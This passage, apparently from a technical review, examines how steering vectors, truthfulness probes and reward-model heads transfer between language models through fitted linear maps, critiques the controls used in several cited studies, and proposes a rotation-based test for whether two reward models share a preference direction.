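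Huang and colleagues also tried a random map, and adding the source vector without any map. Both moved most multiple-choice probabilities towards 50%, as if the model were guessing. The random map may have been too weak a control, though. The reported distances between random and fitted matrices suggest that the random entries were standard normal numbers. Such a matrix makes a vector about 60 times longer, which could disrupt a model whatever the vector's direction. A fairer control would rescale the randomly mapped vector to the length of the one produced by the fitted map.

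*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compared several kinds of map between models with random steering and with the target model's own vectors. A Procrustes rotation performed best at every layer and kept much of the effect of the target model's own vectors, while linear regression was weaker and less consistent. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used a rotation to transfer the weights of truthfulness probes between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. This is closer to transferring a reward head, since both are readouts. The correlation between the two models' truthfulness scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31, which is still lower than the correlation between models in the same family.

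### From small models to large ones in the same family

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer have linearly related activations. They fitted a linear map plus a constant from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using ten million tokens of general text. Because the fit used far more tokens than dimensions and no behaviour labels, the map can't simply reproduce the 9B model's vector.

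In the instruction-tuned models, a vector that suppresses refusals had much the same effect whether it came from the small model or the large one, in a test with 15 responses at each steering strength. Bello and colleagues also steered the larger base model on 13 multiple-choice tasks, including corrigibility and narcissism. For each task, they correlated the model's answers under its own vector with its answers under the transferred vector. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

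These correlations are hard to interpret because much of the variation comes from the questions. At zero steering strength, the two sets of answers are identical, so the correlation is 1 whichever vectors are used. At low strengths, even a random vector might give a high correlation. The formula for transferring a vector also adds the map's constant term. It should leave this term out, because a steering vector is a difference between activations and the constant cancels in the subtraction. As a result, all the transferred vectors share a component that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Steering with the constant alone would show how much it contributes.

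Bello and colleagues used random matrices only in a separate comparison of the two models' sparse autoencoder dictionaries. They report that a linear map from one dictionary to the other left an error of about 114, much lower than for random matrices. But each dictionary has 16,384 entries, and if these have length 1, as is usual, the target matrix has a norm of only 128. A regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of about 113 by chance. The random matrices probably did worse just because their values were larger, so this comparison doesn't support the hypothesis.

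Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, mapped one model's vectors to another's without running any text through the models. A language model's output layer has a vector for each token, and models with the same tokenizer have the same tokens, so their vectors can be matched token by token. Lee and colleagues fitted a least-squares map between two models' vectors for 100,000 tokens, then used it to transfer steering vectors from one model into the middle layers of the other.

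The experiments covered seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and toxicity in four sizes of GPT-2. In most cases, transferred vectors had similar effects to the target model's own. The only other comparison was no steering, so the experiments did not test a random or mismatched map. Token vectors are used to read a model's activations, while steering vectors are added to them, so the same map is exactly right for both only if it is a rotation. The method may work because the fitted maps are close to rotations, or because steering works even with a fairly inaccurate vector.

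Some directions transfer between models better than others. Chen and colleagues found that vectors that make a model answer in another language transferred well for some languages but not others, and that vectors that make it follow format instructions transferred less well.

### Replacing the vector with a similar one

A vector transferred from one model to another can work for reasons unrelated to its specific content. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*. They took the difference between a model's activations for two candidate answers to a story question, mapped it into another model and added it there, pointing towards the correct answer. As a control, they instead added a vector of the same length from a different story with the same correct answer.

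On a set of moral stories, the result depended on the models. Among a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model, the original vectors gave 93.5% accuracy and the substitutes 84.9%, compared with 85.9% without steering. Among three Qwen-based models, a general vector for the correct answer had a strong effect, but the story's own vector was no better than the substitute. On a second set of stories, the original vectors had a clear advantage only among the Qwen-based models, but it was small and didn't improve accuracy.

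Value directions need a similar control. If a helpfulness direction from B raises A's score, the analyst should also transfer directions for other qualities, such as politeness, using the same map and length. If these raise the score just as much, the map may have transferred only a general direction for good answers.

### A head-transplant test for reward models

A reward head is a convenient direction to transfer because the result is easy to check. The analyst maps B's head into A's activation space and tests whether it can use A's activations to identify the answers people prefer.

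The Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B reward models from Skywork that Fein and colleagues tested would be a good first pair, especially as both are 4,096 dimensions wide. The test has four steps:

1. Collect 40,000 prompts with two answers each and no preference labels. Run every text through both models and record the activation that the reward head receives.
2. For each prompt, subtract one answer's activation from the other's, in the same random order for both models. This removes much of what the two answers share, such as their topic.
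3. Fit a Procrustes rotation R from A's differences to B's. In A's space, B's head is then u = R w_B.
4. On new prompts with human labels, count how often u gives the preferred answer the higher score.

*PRISM* (2026) is a precedent for fitting the map between models without labels. It transferred directions from a smaller language model to a larger one with a map fitted only on harmless texts, and used separate texts to select and check the map.

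The map has to be a rotation, because mapping B's head by least squares amounts to training a new head on A to predict B's scores, as shown earlier. Such a head can succeed whenever A's activations contain the necessary information, however it is arranged. It is still useful as one of five comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A's own head | The accuracy to aim for |
| B's head, with a rotation fitted to shuffled texts | What chance and the strongest axes produce |
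| B's head, with a least-squares map | Whether A's activations contain what B's score needs |
| A new head trained on A with 40,000 labelled pairs | What labels achieve with the same number of texts |
| A head trained on B's base model and rotated into A's | How much could transfer before reward training |

The shuffled fit has to be repeated many times because a single shuffle could be misleading. After reward training, even an unrelated direction can separate good answers from bad ones well, but it is equally likely to rank them backwards, so its accuracy could be 70% or 30%. Also shuffling the two answers within each prompt would show how much of the match depends on telling them apart.

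For the last comparison, the analyst uses the preference data to train a linear head on the activations of B's base model. The analyst then rotates this head into A's base model and compares its accuracy with that of a head trained directly on that model's activations. The gap between the two accuracies matters more than the raw accuracy, which will probably be lower than in the reward models.

Accuracy can also make a partial match look better than it is. Suppose A's own head is right on 85% of pairs. If the score gaps from B's head correlate with A's at only 0.5, and the rest of their variation is normally distributed noise, B's head will still be right on about 70% of pairs. The analyst should report this correlation too.

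### What each result would mean

If B's rotated head predicts preferences almost as well as A's own head and clearly better than the shuffled fits, the two models share a direction that predicts preferences. If a head transferred between the base models comes as close to one trained there directly, the shared direction was probably present before reward training. If it does much worse, reward training made the models more alike. Testing whether the similarity depends on shared preference data would require the crossed design described earlier.

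If the least-squares map succeeds where the rotation fails, A's activations may contain the information used to compute B's score in a different arrangement, or the rotation may fit badly along B's head. Rotating readouts for length and topic in the same way would help distinguish these explanations, because a poorly fitted rotation should misplace those readouts too. If the least-squares map also fails while A's own head succeeds, the two models' scores probably depend on different information.

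B's head could also succeed by detecting length or formatting. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs from open preference data sets, so a head that detected only length could reach about 60%. Matching the answers for length would prevent this. Testing on RM-Bench would also reveal a reliance on style, because a head that depended entirely on style would score close to 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. The Normal split is therefore the most informative. The Gemma 2 9B reward model that Wang and colleagues started from scored 70.6% on it. If A's own head reached a similar level and B's rotated head stayed near 50%, any success B's head had on ordinary pairs would probably come from style.
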